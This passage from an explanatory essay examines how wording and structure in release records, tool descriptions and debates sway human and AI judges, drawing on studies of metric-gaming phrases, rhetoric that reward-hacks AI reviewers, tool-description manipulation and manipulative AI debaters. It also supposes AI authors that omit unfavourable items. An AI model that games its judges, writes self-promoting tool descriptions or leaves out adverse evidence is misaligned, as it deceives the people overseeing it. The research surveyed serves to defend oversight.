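| Note on an entry | The same | A reason to take the entry more or less seriously |
| "Other" category | Accepts it without comparing it with the standard categories | A description that the author invented |
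| Code comment | Skips it when running the program | A claim about what the code does |
| Documentation string, a text at the top of a function | Stores it but does not test it | An explanation of how to use the function |
| Text around a formal proof | Ignores it when checking the proof | An explanation of what the theorem means |

A code comment can be wrong for years without making a test fail. Suppose the comment above a saving function reads "never loses data", and a programmer later changes the function so that it abandons the save when the disk is full. If no test covers a full disk, every test still passes, and reviewers who read the comment are still reassured. The text around a proof can be wrong in the same way. A proof checker can accept a theorem that no data is lost while the disk has space, even if the paragraph above it says data is safe in all conditions. A manager who can't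 read the formal statement will rely on the paragraph.

### Custom tags in company accounts

Public companies in the United States file their accounts in XBRL, a machine-readable format in which figures carry tags from a standard list. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, lets a company create a custom tag only if the list has no appropriate one. A company can't create one just because it dislikes the standard tag's label. The SEC's *U.S. GAAP – XBRL Custom Tags Trend* (2024) explains that custom tags accommodate unusual circumstances but can make companies harder to compare. Even with this rule, the average rate of custom tags was 17% in 2024, down from 18% in 2023, according to XBRL US (2025), a consortium that supports the format.

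Some custom tagging is a symptom of poor reporting. *Excessive custom XBRL tag usage in 10-K filings and SEC oversight* (2025) found that firms with weak internal controls were more likely to create custom tags, and that heavy users were more likely to receive letters from the SEC about their disclosures. Under this scrutiny, firms reduced their share of custom tags, and the tags the SEC had reviewed made the accounts more informative for investors.

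Custom tags can also carry information that the standard list has no place for. *Extended XBRL Tags and Financial Analysts' Forecast Error and Dispersion* links them to smaller errors in analysts' forecasts. The smaller errors went with custom tags in the footnotes, while custom tags in the financial statements themselves went with slightly larger errors. Neither study shows that companies use custom tags to mislead. They do suggest that an "other" category is worth keeping if someone besides the author asks why the standard categories don't fit. In a release record, that person might ask why a crash that destroys files is under "other" and not "data loss".

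### Phrases that contain no facts

The crudest way to exploit free text is to add words that happen to raise an automatic score. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six automatic metrics that score how well a summary agrees with its source. They found that some word pairs, including "the document" and "document discusses", were unusually common in high-scoring summaries. They then scored the fragment "the document discusses" as if it were a summary, and did the same with a sentence that merely asserted that the summary agreed with the document.

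On four of the six metrics, these phrases scored over 0.2 higher than the real summaries they replaced, on scales from 0 to 1. Adding a phrase to the end of a real summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its factual errors did. In an example the researchers picked for effect, the score of a sentence about the release of the PlayStation 4 rose from 0.33 to 0.76.

The vulnerable metrics used small, specialised models. The phrases hardly affected GPT-4o mini, which scored summaries from a written instruction, so this trick mostly no longer works. But when the source contradicted common knowledge, GPT-4o mini scored a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate. A rationale could similarly score higher for agreeing with what an AI judge learned in training, whatever the entries show.

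### Rewrites that keep the facts

Newer AI judges still respond to subtler changes. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 120 machine-learning conference submissions of widely varying quality. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each rewrote every paper in six respects, once in each direction. For example, one rewrite put more emphasis on the comparisons in the results, and another put less. Five AI reviewers scored all the versions without being told which was which. The table shows the average change in a paper's overall score, on a scale that runs up to 10.

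| What the rewrite changed | Stronger version | Weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Technical formality | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Complexity of the language | +0.02 | +0.01 |

These shifts are small, but they matter near a threshold. A score of 6 or more counted as a recommendation to accept. Papers received that recommendation 13 percentage points more often with strong emphasis on the evidence than with weak emphasis, and 12 points more often with bold claims of novelty than with cautious ones. The reviewers seem to have mistaken a confident tone for better science, because changes in emphasis and novelty claims moved the scores for soundness and contribution more than the score for presentation.

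The score losses in the table are more troubling than the gains, because an author who describes a result with proper caution can expect a lower score for the same work. In a release record, an honest statement such as "the tests cover only the main functions" might lower the score more than a dishonest boast would raise it.

Before any paper reached the reviewers, software confirmed that the rewrite had kept the citations, labels, code, bibliography and most of the equations. Like a valid record, every version had therefore passed a structural check. The rewriting models had instructions to preserve the findings, but the software did not check whether sentences kept their meaning, so some versions may have changed more than the tone.

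The researchers also tried a strict prompt that told reviewers to require concrete evidence for high scores and not to reward presentation. It lowered the average score from 6.3 to 4.9 but did not consistently make reviewers less sensitive to the rewrites. The reviewers also differed. When Opus 4.8 rewrote papers to emphasise the evidence, GPT-5 mini raised its scores by about 0.7, while Claude Sonnet 5 tended to mark papers down whichever way they were rewritten. As with the edited papers described earlier, the effect could be smaller in a short record.

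### Spin under the required headings

Medical abstracts are closer in form to a record. Many journals require fixed headings, such as purpose, methods, results and conclusion, and authors write freely under each. Researchers call reporting "spin" when it makes a treatment look more beneficial than the results show. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* identified spin in 53 of 93 abstracts (57%), all from heart trials whose main result was not statistically significant.

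*Overstatements in abstract conclusions claiming effectiveness of interventions in psychiatry* found overstatement in a third of the articles it covered, and warns that the conclusion alone gives little sign of it. To catch this kind of spin, the reader has to compare the conclusion with the main result.

Isabelle Boutron and colleagues measured how spin affects readers in a randomised trial, *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014). They collected abstracts of cancer trials that had spin in the conclusion but no significant main result, and rewrote each one without the spin. One abstract described a breast cancer drug as "at least as effective as" its comparator, while the rewritten version concluded that it was "not more effective". Both gave the same figures for the main result. The two versions of each abstract had the same headings, hid the treatment names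 and differed in length by at most 25 words.

Of 300 clinicians, half read an abstract with spin and half read one without. They then rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* reports average ratings of 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be negligible or almost twice the observed difference. Clinicians who read abstracts with spin also rated the trials as less rigorous, at 4.5 against 5.1. Some of them may have sensed a problem and still thought better of the treatment.

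The rewritten abstracts sometimes restored results that the originals had left out, such as the number of deaths, so the trial measured the combined effect of wording and omission. There is also little other research to compare it with. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, a review of 35 reports, found only two that examined how spin affects readers.

Patients may be easier to sway. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, made the same kind of comparison with news stories for patients and their caregivers. For stories about late-stage randomised trials, the average rating was 7.2 with spin and 4.9 without. For stories about earlier stages of research, the gaps were 1.7 and 1.8 points.

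A release record could partly guard against an overstated rationale by always showing the main test results next to it. *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* (Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial in which primary care physicians in Japan read abstracts that all stated the main result clearly, even if the conclusion then overstated it. As a group, the physicians judged these abstracts soundly.

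The defence did not work for everyone. Of the 286 physicians who read an overstated conclusion, 127 (44%) still rated its validity at least 5 out of 10. Those who had led clinical research were better at marking down overstated conclusions, but they were also hard on sound ones. Only 47 of 94 rated a sound conclusion 5 or higher. Their experience seems to have made them harsher as well as more discerning, as the strict prompt did with AI reviewers.

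Spin affected language models more than it affected clinicians. Yun, Zhang and colleagues gave Boutron's abstracts and questions to 22 models, all now old, in *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025). Spin raised the models' average rating of the treatment by 3.38 points, almost five times the effect on clinicians. Even models that could usually identify spin when asked gave higher ratings to abstracts that contained it.

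Asking the model to decide whether the abstract contained spin before rating the treatment reduced the effect to 1.14 points. This worked better than the strict prompt did for paper reviewers, perhaps because the model had to check for a particular fault before giving a rating. The two studies used different models and texts, so that explanation is a guess. The two-step prompt helped less on a second set of 150 abstracts from other medical fields.

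### One sentence in a tool description

Documentation strings used to influence only programmers. Language models now use them to decide which tool to call, so one sentence can determine which program runs. Under the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, each tool has a name, a schema that constrains its inputs, and a description that can contain any text.

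In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models two copies of a tool that worked identically but had different descriptions, and presented them in both orders. They added a fifteen-word sentence to one description, calling the tool the most effective one for its purpose and urging the model to use it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the edited copy correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. The figures were 79.7% and 18.6% when the edited description said the tool was "actively maintained", and 66.7% and 46.5% when it named Google as the developer.

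The models in that study are old. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) tested five newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, using longer descriptions that explained a tool's inputs or outputs rather than boasting about it. These descriptions clearly raised the tool's chance of selection in 21 of 30 comparisons and clearly lowered it in none. It is sensible to prefer the better-explained of two equivalent tools, but an author can exploit that preference by writing more.

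Changes to the input schema had larger effects than changes to the description. When the field for an email's recipient was called `recipient_id` instead of `to`, the models chose that tool only 1% to 10% of the time, probably because the name suggests an account number. The drop disappeared when both tools had the same description of the field. Here the free-text description corrected a false impression created by the field's name, which is a structured part of the format.

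The models also responded to substance. When a request required copying in a second person and only one tool could do it, all five models chose that tool every time. Wording probably matters most when the options are otherwise close, as they are for a manager with six items on each side.

### What each remedy throws away

| Remedy | What it prevents | Useful information it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the field | All influence through that field | Exceptions, reasons and admissions of what the author did not check |
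| Hide it until a first judgement | Influence on that judgement | Context that the reader needs to understand the entries |
| Limit its length or vocabulary | Long arguments or loaded words | Complicated exceptions, and faults that have no approved term |
| Have another system paraphrase it | The author's exact wording | Precise qualifications and justified emphasis |
| Require each sentence to cite an entry | Statements with no link to the evidence | Background knowledge and reports of what is absent |

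Deleting the field is the only remedy in the table that completely closes this route, but the author may move the same sentence into an item description. Deletion also penalises honest authors, who may have nowhere else to report, for example, that nobody ran a load test. A compromise is to withhold the rationale from an AI judge and show it to people.

*BiasBusters* (2025) describes a less drastic version for tools, which narrows the list to tools relevant to the task and then picks one at random. Descriptions no longer affect which of the relevant tools is picked, but the user loses any true information about which tool is better.

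Hiding the rationale until the manager has made a first judgement limits the author's influence, as hiding a confidence label does. But a manager who doesn't yet know that the crash affects only an unsupported device may reject the release and then be slow to reconsider. The software could show factual notes from the start and hold back only the summary, although someone would then have to decide which notes are factual.

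A length limit does little to stop short cues. The sentence that increased a tool's use sevenfold was fifteen words long, and "the document discusses" is three. A limit may also lead authors to cut qualifications first. A fixed vocabulary is stronger because it can exclude words like "excellent" and "only", but authors then have to describe new kinds of fault in terms that don't fit.

Whether paraphrasing helps depends on the instruction. When Yun and colleagues asked the 22 models for plain-language summaries of the cancer abstracts, the summaries kept the spin. Three models that rated the summaries still scored treatments 2.5 to 4.3 points higher if the original abstract had spin. GPT-4o rewrote the second set of abstracts with instructions for removing spin, and the models rated its versions 1.99 points lower on average than the originals. A paraphraser therefore needs instructions on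 what to remove, and it may remove deserved praise as well. It also can't restore a result that the author left out if it is given only the rationale.

Requiring citations prevents an author from introducing claims with no connection to the record. Software can confirm that every sentence cites an existing entry, but not that the entry supports the sentence, so it would accept "The release is in excellent shape (entry 1)." A person or model has to judge whether the entry supports the sentence, and the agent in the evidence-ledger experiment misjudged about a third of such relations. The rule also excludes some of the most valuable statements, such as "nobody has tried this version on older phones," because they have no entry to cite.

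A designer can avoid part of that loss by dividing the rationale into narrower fields. One field could list tests that nobody ran, without requiring citations. Another could hold exceptions, each attached to the entry it qualifies, and a third could explain the confidence value, with a citation for every sentence. Filling in separate fields takes authors longer, and they can still write "none" in the first.

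## How much influence remains when prose is replaced by a structured record?

A designer who keeps dividing and restricting free-text fields ends up with a record that contains almost no prose. Researchers who compare such records with ordinary text sometimes conclude that structure helps, but that can mean several things:

- Structure can lower one bias, for example by making the order of the evidence matter less.
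- It can improve decisions, so that managers approve more sound versions and fewer faulty ones.
- It can reduce residual influence, so that authors have less power to move reviewers by any route.

Any of these can happen without the others. Suppose the order of the evidence in a prose report shifts managers' confidence by 20 percentage points, and a table cuts this to 2. The author of the table can still raise a manager's confidence from 50% to 89% by leaving items out. Decisions could even get worse, because the order of the evidence in the prose report would have led some managers to doubt a one-sided case, whereas the table would leave them all about equally sure of it.

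### A ledger alongside the original text

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) measured which features of evidence change a language model's choice. They wrote 500 fictional scenarios with matched versions that differ in one feature. In one scenario, a trusted record gives a binder's location at 10:00, later messages report its location, and the model must choose whether the evidence better supports the binder being in the upper or the lower cabinet at 14:00.

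The order test moved the later messages above or below the trusted record without changing any of the times. The order effect is the resulting change, in percentage points, in how often a model chose a given answer. The researchers ran the basic test on thirteen models. On the 300 most closely matched scenarios, the order effect was 0.2 points for GPT-6 Sol, 13.8 for GPT-5.4 and 43.7 for Qwen3.5-27B.

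Zhang and colleagues then tried five formats on three Qwen models, using all 500 scenarios. Every format kept the original text, and four of them added something just before the question:

- Original: nothing.
- Padding: source labels and organisational text about as long as the ledger, with no relevant facts.
- Prose: a paragraph that restated each source's track record, the quality and origin of the evidence, and the time of the event.
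- Ledger: the same facts, arranged by source and evidence.
- Ledger with rule: the ledger and a general instruction on how to weigh evidence.

The table shows the size of the order effect in percentage points.

| Format | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.8 | 26.7 | 16.7 |
| Padding | 16.0 | 11.7 | 34.9 |
| Prose | 6.6 | 3.3 | 26.4 |
| Ledger | 2.1 | 2.2 | 26.5 |
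| Ledger with rule | 1.7 | 1.4 | 26.1 |

In the two larger models, the ledger's arrangement accounts for little of the drop in the order effect. The effect fell by 39.7 points in Qwen3.5-27B, of which irrelevant padding accounts for 25.8, restating the facts in prose for 9.4, and the ledger's arrangement for 4.5. In Qwen3.6-27B, the arrangement accounts for 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant. If the study had compared only the original text with the ledger, the ledger would have seemed to remove nearly all of the order effect in both models.

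With irrelevant text added as padding, all three models moved towards the first block, by 15 to 26 points. This offset the bias of the larger models, which had favoured whichever block came last, but added to the bias of Qwen3.5-9B, which had favoured whichever came first. The shift may have occurred because the padding separated the last block from the question. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is right, padding is not a general remedy. A designer who saw only the larger models' results might recommend a format that makes the smaller model more biased.

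### Source reliability and shared origins

The researchers also tested whether models used a source's track record. Two sources supported opposite answers, and one had been right in 7 of 8 earlier cases while the other had been right in 4 of 8. The researchers then swapped the records. A model that always follows the source with the better record would score 100 points, and a model that ignores track records would score 0.

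With the original text, the two larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, scored only 1.0 and 4.6, although they could identify the better source about 99% of the time when asked. Restating the facts in prose raised the scores to 25.6 and 13.6. Putting the same facts in a ledger made no significant difference. The weighting rule had by far the largest effect, adding 39.2 and 47.2 points and bringing both models to about 65. Qwen3.5-9B never scored above 0.6.

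The rule instructed models to consider each source's reliability, the quality of the evidence, whether reports were independent and when the events happened, and not to let the order of the text alone decide the answer. Qwen3.5-9B still had an order effect of 26.1 points with this rule.

The results show a change in what influenced the models, but they don't show that decisions improved, because the disputed scenarios have no official right answer. Following the source with the better track record does seem sensible, since the two track records, taken at face value and leaving the other evidence aside, favour its answer by odds of 7 to 1. In separate versions where a trusted record settled the question, all three models were right every time, whatever the format.

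The rule also gives a slanted author a new opportunity. A false track record would have gained the author almost nothing with the original text, but with the rule it could change the larger models' choices in about two-thirds of cases. The rule removes the influence of the order of the evidence but increases that of the reliability field. A designer who adds such a rule should therefore have software fill in the track records.

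The final test examined whether models double-count evidence from a shared origin, as computed scores can. Two messengers supported the same answer, either by passing on the same original record or by each passing on a separate one. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, a model chose that answer when the records were separate. A model that treated a copy as new evidence would score near 0.

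| Format | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.4 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| Padding | 65.6 | 42.6 | 30.0 |
| Prose | 44.8 | 14.8 | 14.4 |
| Ledger | 54.2 | 25.4 | 36.2 |
| Ledger with rule | 73.4 | 44.8 | 58.2 |

All three models separated copies from independent evidence better with the ledger than with the same facts in prose, by 9.4, 10.6 and 21.8 points. But restating the facts in prose had lowered their scores relative to the original text, and the ledger did little more than reverse that drop. The two larger models still scored slightly lower with the ledger than with the original text. Adding the rule then raised each model's score by about 20 points. These comparisons were not among the 48 that the researchers corrected for multiple testing, so they are less certain than the results on order and reliability.

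Overall, telling a model how to use the evidence had a larger effect than arranging the evidence in a ledger. The format tests covered only three mid-sized models from one family. A model such as GPT-6 Sol is hardly affected by the order of the evidence and already follows the better source every time, so a ledger would improve little on either measure.

### A record instead of the source

Zhang and colleagues' models could always consult the original text. Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, tested what happens when an AI judge sees only a stored record. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 judged 1,500 pairs of answers from three public datasets, which also contain people's preferences between the answers. Each judge saw every pair in both orders under four procedures:

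- Ordinary judging: the model compares the answers, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict.
- Structured judging: the model lists criteria and exact evidence from both answers, then gives a verdict in the same response.
- Stored record: the model first writes down the evidence without naming a winner. A second call to the model reads only that record and gives the verdict.
- Separate records: the model assesses each answer without seeing the other, and a third call compares the two assessments.

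| Procedure | Agreement with people, Claude | Agreement with people, GPT-5 | Verdict changed with order, Claude | Verdict changed with order, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 75.3% | 75.8% | 11% | 8% |
| Structured judging | 76.0% | 75.6% | 9% | 8% |
| Stored record | 71.7% | 70.0% | 19% | 16% |
| Separate records | 67.3% | 69.2% | 19% | 13% |

Structured judging, which asks for criteria and evidence, did about as well as ordinary judging. Replacing the answers with a stored record lowered agreement by 4.3 points for Claude and 5.6 for GPT-5 compared with structured judging, and raised the rate of changed verdicts by 9.5 and 8.0 points, respectively. It also lowered agreement on all three datasets compared with ordinary judging.

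The model that wrote the record was told to list strengths and errors on both sides without choosing between them, and no one was trying to mislead the final judge. Even so, the record seems to have lost important information. In a secondary analysis of Claude's explanations, the judge mentioned people's deciding criterion 73.4% of the time in ordinary judging and 65.2% of the time with a stored record. Another model labelled the explanations, so these figures are rough.

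The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, because the stored-record procedure also adds a second call and prevents anyone from correcting the record. Some of the extra order changes may be random, since neither model's output can be made fully repeatable while it reasons, and random variation can enter at each of the procedure's two or three steps. The experiment also measures agreement with human preferences, which can depend on tone and style that a list of evidence tends to drop. A release decision depends more on facts that fit into entries, so the loss there could be smaller.

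A manager who reads only the release record is in much the same position as the final judge. Singh recommends that the judge see both the record and the original answers. A reviewer who sees both can notice what the record left out, but if the original is persuasive prose, it also exposes the reviewer to the influence the record was supposed to remove.

### AI-written maps compared with text

*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI-written argument maps with 204 people. Each participant answered 15 puzzles, which were logic puzzles in words for some and visual patterns for others. GPT-5.4 wrote a map for each puzzle and turned the same content into text with headings and bullet points. After answering a puzzle, participants read either the map or the text and could then change their answer. Five of the explanations argued for a wrong answer.

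When the explanation for a word puzzle was wrong, people who saw maps followed it 14.4 percentage points less often than people who read text, and they ended with the right answer 12.7 points more often. The whole benefit came from hard puzzles. Even on those, the share of all explanations that people correctly accepted or rejected rose by only 5.7 points, which could be chance. So maps made people less likely to follow a wrong explanation but did not clearly improve their decisions overall.

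On the visual puzzles, people who read maps did worse than people who read text. They corrected wrong explanations 23.3 points less often and rejected right ones 18.6 points more often, perhaps because the maps described the pictures in abstract terms that were hard to match to what people saw. They also spent less time on each puzzle.

In both groups, people gave higher ratings to the format that served them worse. They found maps more demanding and less satisfying than text for word puzzles, but more helpful and engaging for visual puzzles. A company that chooses a format based on its managers' preferences could therefore pick the wrong one.

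In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report a larger advantage for diagrams. They asked 125 students to check AI-written solutions to school mathematics problems and find the faulty step.

| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Found the faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
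| Text shown one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Code-like lines | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% |

The first column is hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group's average. Finding the faulty step is a better test, and the graph group did best on it too. But all three new formats had a problem summary, coloured variables and buttons for moving through the steps. Text with these features did much better than ordinary text, and the three formats' scores for judging solutions did not differ significantly. The extra features could explain much of the graph's advantage over ordinary text.

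Both trials used problems that contain all the facts needed to solve them, so a careful reader could catch an omission by rereading the question. A release manager would find it harder to notice a missing crash report, because the report isn't shown with the map. Wang and colleagues checked 60 maps that argued for wrong answers and found that 30 drew a wrong conclusion from sound evidence, 26 contained false or invented evidence, and only 10 left out something critical. Neither trial compared two valid maps made from the same evidence, so neither measured residual influence.

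### How much of the persuasion comes from the facts

The text in Wang and colleagues' trial was plain and well organised. An AI system could write more forcefully to persuade, and replacing its prose with a structured record would remove that wording. How much influence this removes depends on what makes the writing persuasive.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how much people's opinions changed after they discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The study included 76,977 people in Britain. The researchers instructed the models to use one of eight strategies, including storytelling, appeals to the person's moral values, and supplying facts and evidence. A basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points out of 100. The instruction to supply facts moved them by 10.6 points,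 more than any other strategy. Moral appeals moved them less than the basic instruction did.

The number of checkable claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all experimental conditions, and 75% among models their developers had already trained for general use. Each extra claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. This is evidence against the idea that structure blocks persuasion, because a claim-evidence record removes the stories and appeals but keeps the claims. However, every model in the study wrote in ordinary prose, so the results don't show that a bare list of the same claims would persuade people as much.

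A structured record also removes the conversation. People who read a fixed 200-word message changed their minds by roughly 7 points, and those who talked with the same model moved 2.9 points more with GPT-4o and 3.6 more with GPT-4.5. Letting managers question the AI about its record would probably restore some of this influence, although they may also learn something useful.

Checking that every entry is true might reduce a record's influence less than one would hope. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, it became no more persuasive. The share of a partner's claims that were false also had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that the partner had lied. If an author replaced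 each false claim with a true but selective one, the record could remain just as persuasive.

In the 2026 experiments, the researchers also limited how much the AI could write. Without the limit, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and moved opinions by about 14 points, about 4 points more than champion debaters who had practised against it. When restricted to the debaters' message length and writing speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than they did. The limit cut the number of claims by two-thirds but reduced the effect on opinions by only about 30%.

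These effects faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the average shift had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a manager usually decides soon after reading a record, before the influence has worn off.

The experiment concerned political opinions, and managers may weigh technical evidence more carefully when making release decisions. Still, it suggests that limiting the number of entries could reduce an author's influence without removing it. A limit also gives the author a reason to leave things out. With room for only six entries, the release record's author could list just the six favourable items, unless someone else chooses the items.

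## Does a second, opposing map correct the first?

An opponent could write a second record or map, so that no single author chooses all the items. In the release example, one AI system would argue for release and another against it. If the first left out a crash report, the second would gain by listing it. The manager would also no longer have to imagine the opposing case, which people do poorly when they see only one side's arguments.

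### When rivals reveal everything

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant evidence, assuming that what they disclose can be verified. A sophisticated reader who knows what kind of evidence exists and what the author wants may not need competition. Such a reader can treat missing evidence as unfavourable to the author, which can be enough to bring the evidence out (unravelling). Competition is generally not enough for a less sophisticated or less informed reader, but if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, it can reduce or even remove the reader's need for background knowledge and scepticism.

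*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) restates one of the earlier paper's conditions. If, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known, the only equilibrium is full revelation. In an equilibrium, no party can gain by changing only its own behaviour. The release decision seems to meet this condition. If the version is better than the manager believes, the advocate wants to correct the mistake, and if it is worse, the opponent does.

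*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion for parties with exactly opposed interests who run independent tests. When there are only two possibilities, such as "ready" and "not ready", every equilibrium reveals the truth unless the parties are indifferent to what the reader learns.

### When both sides stay silent

Gentzkow and Kamenica also give an example in which competition leads companies to hide information. Two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company decides whether to let patients find out how well its drug would work for them.

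| | Company B stays silent | Company B reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company A stays silent | A sells to 25%, B to 25% | A sells to 40%, B to 20% |
| Company A reveals | A sells to 20%, B to 40% | A sells to 34%, B to 34% |

Each company does better by staying silent whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing. Yet both companies would sell more if both revealed. If each company could also publish information about its rival's drug, full revelation would be an equilibrium.

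If each party can always supply on its own any extra information that all of them could supply together, competition cannot leave readers with strictly less information than cooperation between the parties would, whatever the parties want. An opponent who can't search the issue tracker doesn't meet this condition.

The silence problem could arise if the manager were choosing between two versions, each with its own AI advocate. If both versions used the same faulty library, neither advocate would gain by mentioning it. An opponent rewarded for arguing against releasing either version would mention it, so what the opponent is rewarded for affects whether the manager hears about the fault.

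An opposing map also can't add information that neither author has. If nobody ran a load test, neither author can report the result. Two AI authors may overlook the same fault, since language models tend to produce the same arguments.

Three further assumptions can fail:

- Disclosure is free. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that when it is costly, an additional party can leave the reader worse off, because each party may disclose less when it expects others to disclose more.
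- The parties disclose at the same time. If they take turns, an advocate may not mention that trial users were happy, because the opponent would reply with their complaints.
- Nobody can bury the other side's evidence under useless messages. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume a reader who processes everything at no cost, which no manager can do.

### Competing senders in the laboratory

*Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) tested the theory with 197 students. A computer drew a ball from a box of three red and seven blue ones, and a receiver earned money for guessing its colour correctly. A sender, who was paid whenever the receiver guessed red, chose whether the receiver got an exact report, a slanted one that called 20% of blue balls red, or no report. A second version of the game added another sender, who was paid when the receiver guessed blue. This sender saw the first report and then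 chose one that could be slanted towards blue.

Receivers guessed correctly 86% of the time with one sender and 93% with two. In theory, a first sender facing a rival should always choose the exact report, but first senders chose it only 34% of the time and chose the slanted one 48% of the time. About 73% of the gain in information came from the second sender's own reports, and the rest came from better reports by the first. An opposing map may therefore help mainly through the items it contains. The threat of exposure seems to matter less, so a manager who doesn't read the second map can't count on the first being much better.

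An opposing map may also make readers too trusting. In an experiment with buyers and sellers, *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition* (Penczynski, Koch and Zhang, 2025) found that competition made sellers disclose more but made buyers less sceptical about what was still missing, which offset the benefit. Describing the market as competitive was enough to change buyers' behaviour. Sheth's *Disclosure of information under competition* also found that competition did not lead to full disclosure. A label such as "challenged by an opposing AI" could therefore make a manager less careful.

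### What happened when AI systems debated

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems with more knowledge than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge picks the winner. They assumed that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Experiments usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong.

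*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether factual claims about the disease were true, read three rounds of argument by GPT-4o, and judged the claims again. They could ask questions during the rounds. The study included 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single adviser.

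In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the claims, each limited to three turns of 100 words. The study had 507 human participants across five conditions and also tested AI judges. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts. For AI judges, it covers only those that were not instructed to hold a particular belief.

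| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 claims | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| People, science and technology claims | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | not tested | not tested |

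In both studies, people became more accurate after a debate but not after hearing from a single adviser. In Rahman and colleagues' data, only 49% of people who started with the right answer kept it when the adviser argued against it. Debate's advantage over the adviser was clear for people with mainstream views (71.1% versus 55.9%) but not statistically significant for sceptics (69.0% versus 64.3%).

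Among the AI judges, debate helped GPT-5.2 but badly misled Gemma 3 4B, a very small model. Claude Sonnet 4's drop after debate could be chance. Three other commercial models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, showed no significant change. All the commercial models were far more accurate after a debate than the people were, because they could already answer most of the questions correctly without one. The title of the 2026 paper can therefore give the wrong impression of which judges were better.

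In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) told the debaters to exploit the judges' weaknesses, which neither of the previous two studies did. They generated 68 debates about four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both could use everything in the story and were told to invent nothing. In 64 of the debates, one side also used a manipulative style: repeated emphasis on early information, logical fallacies, jargon or extra length.

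Each of 369 participants judged one debate. The manipulation moved their verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to show which styles worked. A typical attempt would probably have a smaller effect, because the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges.

People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this gap, because each story kept the same order throughout and the two in which the truthful side spoke second may have been harder. Participants who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who gave explanations. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with the hope that a list of evidence would help.

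### Do AI debaters argue better for what they believe?

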